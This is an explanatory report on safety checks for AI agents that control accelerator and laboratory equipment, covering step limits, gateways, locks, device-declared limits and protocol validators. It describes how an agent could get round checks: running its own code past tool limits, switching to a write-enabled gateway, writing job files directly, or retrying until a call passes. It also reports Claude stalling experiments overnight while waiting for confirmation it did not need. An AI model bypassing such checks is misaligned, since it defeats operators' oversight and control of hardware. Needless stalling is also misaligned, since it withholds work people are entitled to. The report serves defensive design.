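The step limit is a simple state-aware check, because it compares the new value with the present one. Osprey's example is a motor with a range of −100 to 100 and a largest step of 2. A command to go from 5 to 50 is within range, but the check blocks it. An agent could still reach 50 in 23 permitted steps, which gives an operator time to intervene if one is watching. Limits on individual channels also miss bad combinations of settings, such as several correctors that together push the beam off course. Du and colleagues recommend that the control system itself enforce a list of forbidden combinations wherever possible.

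Some of Osprey's options weaken these checks. A facility can require approval for every call to a tool, skip approval, or choose a "selective" setting that lets Claude, the model running the agent, decide whether a person needs to approve. Approval then no longer depends on code outside the model, so a model that has misunderstood the request also decides whether anyone reviews the result. The ALS requires an operator's approval for every write.

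A published version of Osprey's connector code blocks a write that breaks a limit, but if the limit check crashes with an unexpected error, the connector logs a warning and sends the write anyway. A later version may have changed this, and a facility can check its own version by making the limit check crash on a test system.

### Refusing a bad value or clamping it

EPICS controllers have their own limits, which can behave differently from Osprey's. Lange (2024) explains in *Changing runtime limits with Channel Access* that an analogue output has two sets of limits. The "drive limits" replace any value outside them with the nearest limit. The "operating range" is only a hint to display programs, so an engineer cannot rely on it as a safety limit.

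Clipping can also turn a typing error into a large movement. A proposal on the EPICS website describes a user who wants to change a value from 0.5 to 0.6 but types 60. The controller sets it to 10, the upper limit. The proposal would add a mode that rejects the value and leaves the output at 0.5. A validator in front of the controller should also reject out-of-range values, because if a model outputs 60, that is an error, and the operator is unlikely to have wanted 10.

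By default, Osprey treats a write as confirmed once the controller acknowledges it. A stricter setting reads the channel back and would report 10 where the agent had asked for 60. For a setpoint, reading back the same channel the agent wrote to shows which number the controller stored, but it doesn't measure the current in the magnet.

### Approving a script

In the ALS demonstration, a user asked the agent to measure the height of the electron beam while changing the gaps of the insertion devices. These devices are rows of magnets along the beam, and changing the gap between the rows affects both the X-rays and the beam. The agent had to find the smallest and largest gap each device had used in the past three days, then move the device from its largest gap to its smallest and back, sampling 30 points and measuring the beam height five times at each. It planned the task, wrote the Python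 code and ran it. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, and that the measurement took about an hour. The beam height did not depend on the direction in which the gap moved.

Taking the range from recent operation was sensible because the machine had just run safely at those gaps, but the idea came from the user's request. A less careful user might have asked for the full mechanical range, and only the facility's limits or an attentive operator would have prevented its use.

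Approving a script is also harder than approving a single write. An operator can judge "Write 1.7 A to this corrector?" at a glance, but has to read the code to know what a script will write. The script steps each device through about 60 positions, counting both directions, and takes about six seconds at each, so in an hour it can cover about ten devices with roughly 600 writes.

In Osprey's current design, the limit check that runs before a tool call covers `channel_write` but not the tool that executes code. The connector's check covers generated code only if that code goes through the connector. An earlier page of Osprey's documentation, *Control System Integration*, describes searching generated code for text patterns that indicate a control-system operation, to trigger approval. This search has the same weakness as the Duke filter's syntax screen.

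### From prompts to gateways

Telling the model about a limit is the easiest and weakest measure. Du and colleagues advise facilities to treat an agent as a fallible operator. Prompts and skills (written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them) can describe a limit, but the model may misread or misapply it. A facility can give Osprey's code generator local examples and safety patterns to follow. These probably improve the code, but the generator can still produce code that doesn't follow them.

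A check inside a tool enforces a limit. *EAA*, an agent for APS beamlines, has tool functions that check whether motor positions and similar values are within reasonable ranges. If a value is out of range, the tool returns an error, which the agent reads before trying again (*EAA*, 2026). Retrying works well for a slipped decimal point, but if the model keeps adjusting the value until the call passes, without correcting the underlying mistake, the value may end up at the edge of the permitted range.

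As with the hot plate, an agent that can run its own code can bypass the check, because any program that can reach an EPICS controller over the network can attempt a write. *EAA* reduces this risk by requiring human approval for its Python and Bash tools by default, and it can run them in a container that restricts access to files and the network.

A gateway moves the check off the agent's computer. *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans, 2005) describes the EPICS gateway, a program that sits between the computers that request data and the controllers that hold it, typically on a machine with several network cards. Its configuration lists the variable names it will serve, and for any other name it replies that it has no such variable. It can make variables read-only and log every write, but it cannot allow access that the controller refuses. When the guide was written, the APS had about 60 gateways.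 The main one gave office computers read-only access to the accelerator, and each experimental team had another, through which it could write only to its own equipment.

Du and colleagues think the most robust place to separate read access from write access is a dedicated gateway for agents. A restriction set there applies whichever model, tool or script sends the request, and nobody can remove it by editing the agent's code. They would make every channel read-only by default and allow writing only to those a task needs.

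However, the gateway has to be the agent's only route to the channels. An EPICS program finds its server through an environment variable, which a script can change. Osprey's sample configuration gives separate addresses for a read-only gateway and one that accepts writes. If the agent's computer can reach both, a script can connect to the second, so the network has to block that route whenever the agent should only read. The gateway described in the guide also allows every channel if it starts without a list, and returns to its default rules if a reload of its rules fails. A facility should therefore test a new gateway with a write that it should reject. The list contains only channel names, so limits on the values of permitted channels have to be set elsewhere.

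*Lightfall* (2026), which describes another beamline control platform, explicitly excludes its agent and tools from the equipment's safety system and leaves safety to the device controllers and independent hardware. When someone installs a new plugin in Lightfall, the agent automatically gains access to the plugin's interface, subject to the platform's access controls. In Osprey, by contrast, a new channel remains closed until someone adds it to the allow-list.

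### One command for an image, or several

Du and colleagues recommend giving an agent a single command, `acquire_image`, for taking an X-ray image of one spot on a sample, rather than a separate command for each device. The agent supplies the location and a few other parameters, and ordinary code moves the stage, opens the shutter, reads the detector and closes the shutter.

The APS uses this design at its 26-ID nanoprobe, a beamline for very fine X-ray imaging. In one session, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary in the sample. The agent found the boundary in earlier images, fitted a line to it and calculated its centre as about x = 1000, y = −2624. It then sent one `acquire_fine_scan` command with those coordinates.

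When the agent sends separate commands, each one can be valid while the sequence is wrong. The agent might open the shutter before the stage has stopped and expose the wrong part of the sample, and X-ray damage to a delicate sample is permanent. It might also stop halfway. Du and colleagues warn that requests to a model can fail because of rate limits or a hung server. If that happened just after the agent opened the shutter, the sample would stay in the beam until the model recovered or someone noticed. With the single command, a tested program closes the shutter even if the model has gone offline. Validation is also easier, because the validator can check the location and exposure together instead of tracking three devices over several calls.

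A scan location can be valid but still be the wrong place to scan. At another APS beamline, 12-ID, software finds the edge of the sample in live camera images and confines the scan to the area inside it. Because the limit is based on the sample on the stage, it still applies after someone changes the sample. It would prevent a scan of the empty holder, but it would not prevent a scan of the wrong feature on the sample.

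The single command is less flexible than control of individual devices. If the images come back blank, the agent may need to move one device at a time to find out whether the shutter or the detector is at fault, and `acquire_image` cannot do that. A new kind of measurement has to wait until somebody writes and tests a command for it. Du and colleagues therefore keep access to individual devices as an exception for setup and diagnosis. That seems right, provided this access requires stricter approval than the normal route, because it brings back the risk of a bad sequence of commands.

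Accelerator staff also have to choose between letting an agent write its own procedure and having it start an existing one. The ALS agent wrote its own scan, whereas an APS agent that measures emittance (the spread of the electrons in position and direction) starts an existing routine. It selects the configuration, runs the scan of magnet settings and returns the fitted results. Du and colleagues consider this approach more robust when a validated routine is available.

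### When a check goes out of date

In the corrector request, the current could change between the reading of 1.2 A and the write of 1.7 A. While the first operator considers the request, a second operator might lower the current to 0.2 A. The write would then raise it by 1.5 A, although the first operator had approved a change of 0.5 A. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The connector's second limit check would catch it if the channel had a suitable step limit, such as 1 A. Even then, the current could change in the short interval between the second check and the write.

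The same error can cause a collision at a beamline. For example, an agent might check that the detector is well back and move the sample stage forward while a scientist at another screen checks that the stage is well back and moves the detector forward. Each command was safe when its client checked it.

One remedy, which Du and colleagues recommend, is to tie each approval to a particular target, change and set of conditions, and to recheck these just before execution. The operator's approval of 1.7 A would then be valid only while the current is still 1.2 A.

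An exclusive lock lets only one client at a time command the equipment and makes the others wait or refuses them. The lock has to cover agents, scripts, notebooks and control screens, since a client that ignores it can still move the stage. Du and colleagues add that it should record its owner, expire safely if the owner crashes, and allow an operator to revoke it. To prevent the collision, the agent would have to hold the lock from its first check until the stage stopped. If a person has to approve the command, holding the lock while they decide could block everyone else for minutes, so it is more practical to take the lock after approval and check again.

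Many APS beamlines already have something close to a lock in Bluesky, a Python system for running experiments. Its Queue Server runs one plan, or prepared procedure, at a time. The APS built a tool server, BAIT MCP, that passes an agent's commands to this queue. The agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the Queue Server rejects any write because the scan occupies its only slot. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the queue cannot stop an operator from moving a motor by hand or a second program from writing directly to EPICS. BAIT MCP also leaves approval to the software running the agent, so if that software has no approval step, the hardware moves without review.

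Permissions can also go out of date. Bluesky's *Features and Configuration* describes lists of allowed and forbidden plans and devices for each group of users, and a group with no list of allowed plans can't run any. A queued plan may fail to start if someone withdraws a permission. This is safer than the Duke filter, where an old approval remains valid after the limits change. But the lists don't restrict what a plan does once it is running, so a permitted plan can still use a device that the user could not select directly. They also contain nothing about the sample, which someone may have changed since the plan was queued.

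Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API* has a lock that a scientist can apply before entering the hutch, the enclosure around the experiment, so that agents and remote users cannot start anything while the scientist is inside. The documentation warns that the lock is not meant for access control. It also doesn't stop a queue that is already running, so the scientist has to stop the queue first.

The APS accelerator has no such queue. Every beamline depends on the accelerator, and its control system has a few million channels with no natural boundaries like those between beamlines. Some variables mark equipment that an automated program is changing and prevent another program from starting, but Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues report that this has not been a problem in practice, because the agents have so little write access. They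 expect to need explicit arbitration as agents become more autonomous and more sessions run at once.

### What the agents do at present

Most of Osprey's work at the APS accelerator is reading data. One agent searched two years of archived data for beam position monitors that kept dropping out, and identified the worst for repair. Another looked for the cause of a 60 Hz motion of the beam and found a power supply with a much stronger 60 Hz signal than its neighbours. Staff have scheduled that supply for inspection. To get the data, the agent had to configure and fire a trigger for the recording equipment, so even diagnosis can involve commands. The APS lets agents change the beam itself only through defined measurement procedures, such as the emittance scan in the injector, which supplies electrons to the ring. An allow-list and per-channel limits apply to those writes.

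These papers offer operating experience and design advice, but none measures how many unsafe commands the checks stopped. Hellert and colleagues state that their system strictly upheld the facility's safety constraints, but their evidence is one successful experiment, and they report no attempts to break the constraints. Du and colleagues don't say how many writes the agents requested, how many the gate blocked, or how often an operator approved a mistake. The Duke group did test its filter with scripts written to get past it. Most sessions at the APS were read-only, so a record without incidents there would be weak evidence that the checks work.

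Facilities could get some of these numbers from their logs of tool calls. Measuring how well operators catch errors would require a test in which some of the requests they review deliberately name a plausible but wrong channel. Osprey includes a mock control system that accepts any channel name, so a facility could run that test without risking its beam.

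## Device-declared limits in the Model Hardware Standard

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification in which each device's driver contains the device's description and limits. Staff at the ALS instead keep the agent's limits in a database built for one machine. A biology laboratory may own a dozen instruments, each from a different vendor, and have nobody to build such a database. The MHS project began as a collaboration with Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and the preview is open to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

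### How a device describes itself

An MHS driver accepts a small set of basic commands. In Anthropic's examples, a "read" command gets a temperature and a "write" command sets one. The driver also describes the device in a standard format, so an agent can find it on the network and use it without a custom translator.

An agent needs some facts that are not in any code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write these facts in ordinary language in the driver's tags, and they can also let an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the speed and angles of a robot arm as examples of such limits.

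An enforced limit is a form of output validation, because ordinary code checks each command against it. A tag that reads "let the rotor stop before opening the lid" is only advice to the model unless someone writes it into the driver as a rule. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how a tag becomes an enforced limit. If a language model converts the tags, it could write 1500 where the user said 150, and the driver would enforce the wrong number. Someone should check every limit against the manual before the first run.

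Manufacturers are better placed to set these limits. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic is working with device makers on products that come with MHS installed. But a manufacturer sets the same limits for every customer. A hot plate would arrive with a limit of 150 °C even if the lab planned to heat carbon disulfide, which can ignite below that temperature.

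An agent can reach the driver through MCP, a command line, or code files, which are programs that chain commands to one or more devices. Code files suit long tasks and tasks that are too fast for the model to reason about each step. A limit inside the driver applies to all three routes, whereas the check that Osprey runs before a tool call covers single writes but not generated code.

MBF Bioscience is building an MHS driver for ScanImage, its software for laser-scanning microscopes. The driver, which is still in testing, validates the whole configuration before it arms a scan, so it could catch bad combinations of settings that limits on individual settings would miss. Only a short list of parameters can change during a run, and an emergency stop bypasses queued commands and goes straight to the hardware.

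### What is public, and what existed before

Outsiders cannot yet check how well MHS drivers enforce their limits. On August 29, noze's *Model Hardware Standard* noted that the text of the standard, its licence, a test suite for drivers and a written security model were missing. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source and publish its findings after the preview. In early December 2026 there was no sign of an open release or an independent test, so the evidence on MHS comes from Anthropic and the partners it admitted to the preview.

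Laboratories already had open standards for connecting instruments. In SiLA 2, which dates from 2018, each instrument publishes a typed, machine-readable description of its functions, and other programs can find the instrument over the network. OPC UA is a communication standard from industrial automation. Its extension for laboratory and analytical devices, LADS, came out in January 2024 and covers information such as whether a device is calibrated.

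SiLA 2 lets developers give a parameter a minimum, a maximum and a unit, and it includes an optional lock. An essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, cites the criticism that SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits or reserve an instrument for one user. That criticism goes too far, and it comes from the developers of a competing protocol, who have their own product to promote.

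The more important difference is that SiLA 2 and LADS were designed for scheduling programs, whose possible actions are fixed before the run, while MHS adds explanations for a model that chooses its actions as it goes. These explanations may help the model send better commands, but they don't make a range check any stronger. A laboratory with SiLA 2 instruments could already put a validator in front of them.

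### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to connect a liquid handler (a pipetting robot), a plate reader (which measures the light from each small well in a plastic tray), a robot arm and several cameras. The equipment was spread across three computers. noze reports that writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation.

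Before the experiment, the team induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

None of these faults involves a value outside its range. A command to carry a plate to the reader is well formed and within every limit, but wrong only because the reader is in use. The system must therefore have checked the state of the equipment. It also failed closed when it lost a camera.

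Six tests are too few to establish a rate. Even if the faults had been a random sample of those the laboratory will encounter, blocking all six would be compatible with a system that misses up to 39% of such faults. The team also chose the faults, and all of them were present before the run began. The tests therefore did not cover faults that occur during a run, such as a plate slipping from the gripper halfway to the reader. These are harder to handle because the system has to bring moving equipment to a safe stop instead of refusing to start.

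An agent may also be able to bypass the drivers. A scheduling program controls the robot arm and watches a folder for job files. An agent with command-line access to the computer running that program could put a job file in the folder directly, and the limits in the MHS driver would not apply. The laboratory can prevent this by letting only the driver write to the folder.

### QuEra's laser

QuEra builds quantum computers from single atoms, which it controls with lasers. A feedback loop locks each laser to an exact frequency, but a disturbance such as vibration can break the lock. The laser may then settle at a neighbouring frequency, where it is stable and appears to be locked correctly. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to return it to the correct frequency. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company gave this problem to Claude on a test system with about $700,000 of hardware.

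Claude used MHS to try recovery methods on the laser, read the results and revise its code. The finished program reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and applies a matching recovery. It reports success only if the laser is locked and a separate measurement shows the right wavelength. The separate measurement is essential because a laser locked at the wrong wavelength would pass the lock check.

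QuEra ran 100 trials for each of seven types of disturbance. The program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), taking between 1 and 14 seconds, and correctly reported failure in the other five. All five failures came from the same equipment condition, so another laboratory's failure rate would depend on how often that condition occurs there. The laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times without any deliberate disturbance and recovered automatically each time.

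The language model wrote the program but took no part in the 700 trials. The program is deterministic, and engineers can read it. The 99.3% therefore measures how well the program recovers a laser. It doesn't show how often MHS blocks a dangerous command or how safely a model controls a laser directly. The result does support letting the model experiment on a test system and deploying only the resulting program in the laboratory. Engineers can then test that program hundreds of times before relying on it. The Duke filter, by contrast, has to check each new script before it has ever run on the trap.

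In QuEra's second task, tuning the lock, the model is still in the loop. The agent adjusted 12 interacting settings, and whenever a combination broke the lock, the system detected this and restored the previous settings. The laser never jumped to a wrong frequency in about 12,500 evaluations. With the final settings, the lock held throughout a 19-hour test. At the earlier rate of 1.6 breaks an hour, it would have broken about 30 times. Measurements from an instrument that the agent could not influence confirmed that the agent's settings matched a specialist's and also removed a source of noise that the specialist had missed.

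This kind of trial and error is safe for a laser because losing the lock does no lasting harm, but a laboratory could not use it on its only sample.

QuEra's figures differ in places from those in the longer account on Anthropic's website, which noze summarises:

- **Time to write the old recovery script.** QuEra puts it at two to three weeks for a team of four, and the other account at several months. QuEra (2026) repeats the shorter figure in its press release. It is the more credible of the two, since QuEra employed the team. By Anthropic's account, that script worked 58% of the time.
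- **Number of agents.** QuEra refers to a single agent, while the other account describes four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. Both descriptions can be true of one model.
- **Improvement from tuning.** QuEra reports a fivefold cut in frequency noise. The other account reports a tenfold fall in the error signal that the agent was trying to minimise, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. These are probably two different measurements.
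- **Amount of tuning.** QuEra counts about 12,500 evaluations and the other account 363 experiments. The numbers would agree if each experiment included about 34 evaluations, but neither account confirms this.

### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS for an assay that measures the total protein in a sample. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a thick protein solution. It arrived at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. According to noze, Genentech's experts considered these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

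Bubbles caused more trouble. They form easily in thick solutions, where they distort the volume the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and spoil the final optical reading. When bubbles caused an error, Claude treated it as a software fault and retried in the same well with different parameters. Each retry stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that the robot should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson was recorded in written skills for later use.

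A limit on pipetting speed would not have stopped the retries, because a permitted speed can still make bubbles. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* warn of a related problem with wells that a robot uses more than once. The software bases the mixing volume on how much liquid the well held at the start. If a well starts with 100 microlitres, the robot might mix by drawing up 80 and pushing it out again. After the robot has removed 60 microlitres, only 40 remain, and the same mixing command will draw in air.

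A validator could catch this mistake by tracking the total volume in each well. It could also refuse a second retry in the same well after an error. That rule would sometimes block a harmless retry, but it requires no knowledge of bubbles and would limit the damage from unforeseen faults. The saved skill is weaker protection because the model may fail to apply it.

### Protecting the experiment as well as the device

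After the fault tests, the Carnegie Mellon agent ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug. At high concentrations the readings stopped rising, and the curve fitted poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). The agent discarded the plate, cut the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and, without being asked or getting approval, reran the experiment on a fresh plate. The second curve fitted well, and the agent accepted it.

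The agent acted within its authority, because the team had designed the workflow to let it judge the curve and adjust the range. An expert would probably have done the same. But every command in the rerun was harmless to the equipment, so no device limit would have prevented the rerun even if the plate had held the last of a patient's tissue.

Reruns can also make a result less reliable. If a flawed experiment has a 30% chance of producing a good curve by luck, an agent that runs four plates has a 76% chance of getting at least one good curve. A scientist who sees only the accepted plate cannot tell that others were rejected, so the record has to include them.

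*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* separates three permissions that the Carnegie Mellon agent had at once: to judge a measurement, to use another plate and to change the experiment. A laboratory can grant them separately. Code can easily enforce the last two, because a validator can count plates and check that the top concentration stays within a range chosen for the experiment. It is harder to write a rule for whether a measurement is good enough, as the example of the lucky curve shows.

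Even a read command can use up a sample. In fluorescence microscopy, a laser makes dye molecules in the specimen glow, and the light gradually destroys the dye. Software treats a request for an image as a read, but taking the image exposes the specimen to the laser. A system that requires approval only for writes would allow this exposure without approval. Each command therefore needs to be classified by its physical effect.

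Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at Janelia, says that the limits in MHS keep an agent from accidentally bleaching a sample with too much laser power, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* A power limit does prevent that mistake, but it doesn't restrict the number of images, and a thousand exposures at a permitted power can also bleach a specimen. If the limit is a percentage of the laser's maximum output, the light reaching the specimen may also change as the equipment ages. A validator could add up the exposure for each specimen if someone tells it when the specimen changes.

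An experiment can go wrong without any bad command. Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes a platform for automated biology, used MHS to measure pipetting precision across 9,143 dispenses. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. To fix this, the company had to redesign the experiment, for example by dispensing in random order.

Tetsuwan reports that its improved model beat the manufacturer's specification in 33 of 45 sessions (p ≈ 0.003), while Anthropic reports 31 of 45 (p ≈ 0.001) for the same comparison. A standard sign test gives p ≈ 0.0025 for 33 wins and p ≈ 0.016 for 31, so Tetsuwan's p-value matches its count and Anthropic's does not. Tetsuwan's version is probably the right one.

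### Asking a person first

A person who approves commands also acts as a validator and can catch mistakes that no limit covers. At Carnegie Mellon, a reviewer could have asked whether the sample was replaceable before the agent discarded the plate. At QuEra, the laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas.

Claude often delayed QuEra's experiments by waiting for confirmation before any action it judged even slightly risky, and some sat paused all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. But the model decided when to request confirmation, which leaves the same gap as Osprey's "selective" setting. A code-enforced list of actions that always need approval would close that gap and keep the agent from stopping for trivial ones.

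The 363 tuning experiments took 16 hours, or one every 2.6 minutes, and anyone asked to approve each one would soon be clicking "yes" by reflex. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends approving a whole procedure and a budget in advance and asking only about significant departures. For the dose-response experiment, the team might allow one rerun with a top concentration between 50 and 200 micrograms per millilitre and require approval for a second. The reviewer would then get few enough requests to consider each one, and the request should include the failed curve and the number of plates left.

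Waiting is also not always safe. A laser can stay unlocked until morning without harm, but in Genentech's type of protein assay the colour keeps developing, so a plate left overnight pending approval will give misleading readings. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a reaction that copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. In Anthropic's short summary, the agent halts the reaction at the right moment. In the fuller account in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, it asks the researcher whether to stop, and cools the sample to 4 °C if the answer is yes. If no answer comes, the cycles presumably continue. A laboratory therefore has to choose in advance what each procedure does when nobody replies, and for this reaction cooling the sample may be a better default than continuing the cycles.

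## Checking chemistry protocols and laboratory safety rules

A chemistry protocol is a list of steps such as adding, heating and transferring, and the danger often comes from how the steps combine. For example, if a robot adds bleach and hydrochloric acid to the same vial, they release chlorine, a toxic gas. A validator that examines one addition at a time would pass both additions, because each is safe on its own.

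### Protocol languages with a fixed vocabulary

XDL, the chemical description language, is a bounded command interface for whole procedures. An XDL file lists the hardware, the reagents and the steps in chronological order. A step might be `<Add reagent="hydrochloric acid" vessel="flask" volume="10 mL"/>`. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (2023) describes CLAIRify, an early system that used the language model GPT-3 to translate natural-language instructions into XDL. A verifier then checked whether the result followed XDL's rules and would compile. If not, CLAIRify put the errors into a new prompt and GPT-3 tried again. Only files without errors went to the program that plans the robot's movements.

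Passing the verifier guaranteed only that the XDL was syntactically valid. The step above is equally valid whether the flask contains water or bleach.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to individual instruments. Each instrument has a driver, and an agent can call only the driver methods that engineers have reviewed. Before a command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that the command exists, that it has all its inputs, and that their types and values are allowed. An agent may help improve a driver between experiments, but it cannot rewrite one during a run.

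Each PUDA command is deliberately limited to one device action, such as dispensing a volume, so that the software can check and log every step separately. The agent decides the order of the commands, so it can build a dangerous protocol entirely out of reviewed commands. At the Advanced Photon Source, by contrast, tested code sets the order of steps in the `acquire_image` command. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that PUDA does not certify chemistry safety, which they leave to driver checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval. For riskier actions, such as heating a reactor or using up a sample, they suggest the approval prompts that coding agents already have. As with BAIT MCP, approval then depends on the software that runs the agent.

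*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, calls this problem the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that an AI can write commands that are syntactically correct but physically dangerous. Its main example is a command to add a catalyst all at once, which would overheat a reactor that could handle the same amount added slowly. The framework would treat each operation as a transaction, as a database does. The software logs the request, locks the equipment and reads its state, simulates the operation, and tests the simulated result against the safety limits. If the result passes, the software sends the command and then confirms that the equipment reached the intended state. If any stage fails, the transaction aborts and rolls back.

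The comparison with databases fails for rollback, because no command can separate two liquids that a robot has mixed. A later paper from the same group, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has each device's description mark irreversible operations as "non-compensable", so that the software can require a higher level of approval for them or forbid automatic retries. Both papers mainly present designs. *Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst example as a case in which the checks prevented a runaway reaction, but the later paper still lists systematic hardware and safety tests as future work.

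### AutoLabs, where a language model reviews the protocol

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a commercial liquid-handling workstation. A supervisor agent talks to the user and delegates to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write out the protocol in a simple fixed format (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, *AutoLabs*, 2026).

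A language model then reviews the protocol in one of two ways. In the guided version, it works through a checklist of seven items:

- Each chemical goes in with as few steps as possible.
- Solids are in milligrams and liquids in microlitres.
- Heating, stirring and mixing have enough time.
- The plate format matches the vials.
- The solvents are suitable and their volumes correct.
- Each transfer has the right source and destination.
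- Each addition has the right tag for the dispensing tool.

In the unguided version, the model receives its original instructions and the whole conversation with the user, looks for any mistake, and may revise the protocol up to five times.

The model's prompt includes the workstation's constraints, such as vial sizes and parameter limits. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that no schema or program enforces these constraints and that the prompt cannot guarantee compliance, especially in a long conversation. After the model's review, mostly rule-based code translates the steps into the workstation's file format, and a person checks the experiment before it runs. Output validation in the strict sense requires ordinary code, so the model's review does not qualify. The closest equivalents in AutoLabs are the translator, which can write only the kinds of step it supports, and the workstation's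 own software, which has to accept the file.

The team tested 20 configurations of AutoLabs ten times on each of five experiments, for a total of 1,000 runs. The experiments ranged from eight calibration samples of naphthalene to a synthesis with six reaction times and several plates. The configurations differed in the number of agents, the use of calculation tools, the type of review and the model (GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini or a mixture). Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

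Panapitiya and colleagues judged the best configuration to be the one with several agents that used o3-mini throughout and followed the checklist. Its typical error in chemical amounts was about 3% of the range of correct amounts. The same setup with a single agent matched the expert's list of steps most closely, with an F1 score of about 0.87. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of generated steps that belong in the protocol with the share of required steps that the model included.

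The workstation's software loaded every file for the first four experiments and occasionally had trouble with the fifth. The protocols an expert produced with AutoLabs all ran in simulation, where the robot's arms do not move. The team ran only the two simplest experiments on the real robot, and both mix solutions without a chemical reaction. The team has not physically tested the three syntheses, where a bad protocol could do more harm.

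### What a model can notice

The second experiment shows why a chemist might want a language model as a checker. The request called for up to 1% ethylene carbonate in each 500-microlitre vial, using a stock solution that is 1% ethylene carbonate. A vial at 0.4% needs 2 microlitres of pure ethylene carbonate, which takes 200 microlitres of stock. The models without reasoning treated the stock as pure, which would put only 2 microlitres of stock in the vial, a hundredth of the correct amount. The workstation can dispense either volume, so a range check would not catch the error.

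A reviewer that can interpret the phrase "1% solution" can catch this mistake. The unguided review cut the error in chemical amounts by 37% in the weakest configuration and by more than half in the others. Part of that gain may come from the change of model, because the unguided review used o3-mini even where GPT-4o had written the protocol. Fixed code could catch the same mistake by multiplying each volume by the concentration of its stock and comparing the total with the target, but someone would first have to convert the chemist's sentence into numbers, which is the step the models got wrong.

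A model can also detect a missing step. When a request did not mention cooling the plate after heating, AutoLabs omitted the cooling step about half the time. A validator that checks commands one by one would miss this omission because there is no command to check.

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of checker for a low-cost pipetting robot. It gives a language model a database of rules for each type of experiment and has it examine the robot's code. In one example, a protocol uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control that should contain no DNA. The code is valid, but the tip contaminates the control. On 24 protocols, *AEGIS* reached an adjusted F1 of 0.97, better than the rules or the model alone. The benchmark is small, but the result makes sense because the rules specify what to look for and the model can recognise a violation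 in code that nobody anticipated.

### What a model checker gives up

AutoLabs's reviewer rewrites the protocol, so it can make the protocol worse. The unguided review often split the addition of water into several unnecessary steps, though this did little harm if the total was still correct. A validator could not have introduced this fault, because it only passes, blocks or escalates a protocol.

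The writer and the reviewer can also make the same mistake. In the strongest configurations, o3-mini filled both roles. The unguided reviewer receives the whole conversation, so a false instruction planted there could mislead both.

The review also lacks a firm stopping criterion. Panapitiya told R&D World, a trade publication, that the check can repeat until the system is "confident" that no errors remain. A model can be confident and wrong, and reaching the five-pass limit doesn't make the last version correct. Fixed code, such as the Duke filter, at least returns the same result for the same protocol every time.

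Fixed code does not help if the model gives it the wrong input. AutoLabs has a function that calculates the concentration of a percentage solution from its name. For a bottle of 28% ammonia, the agent passed the name "ammonia", and the function returned the wrong concentration. An allow-list of the bottles in the laboratory, with the concentration stored against each one, would remove this error because the agent would pick a bottle instead of writing a name. Panapitiya and colleagues also describe these functions inconsistently. In one passage, the functions take molecular weights from a curated database, but in the methods section, the functions get them from a language model.

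Human review caught some of these problems but not all. One expert in laboratory automation worked through the five experiments with AutoLabs and improved most of the results, but did not notice that AutoLabs had omitted stirring in the third experiment and assigned caps to the wrong plate in the fourth. Some vials in the fourth experiment contain methanol, which boils at about 65 °C, and the protocol heats them to 80 °C. If the heated plate was the one without caps, those vials would give off flammable vapour. Three people without chemistry expertise, who only answered the system's questions, got less accurate protocols for the simple and moderately difficult experiments than AutoLabs produced alone.

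Code can easily find a missing cap once someone has written the rule that a heated plate needs one. Panapitiya and colleagues recommend that an expert oversee the design and automated validation check the details.

### LabGuard, where a model translates the rules in advance

Laboratories already have many safety rules, but they are written in manuals and data sheets as sentences that a robot's controller cannot apply. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji et al., 2026) uses a language model to translate each sentence into a structured record. Ordinary code then turns the record into a guard, which checks the robot's actions. No language model runs while the robot is working, so the guards behave consistently and people can read them beforehand.

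One rule about hydrochloric acid says: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach. The translation has six fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
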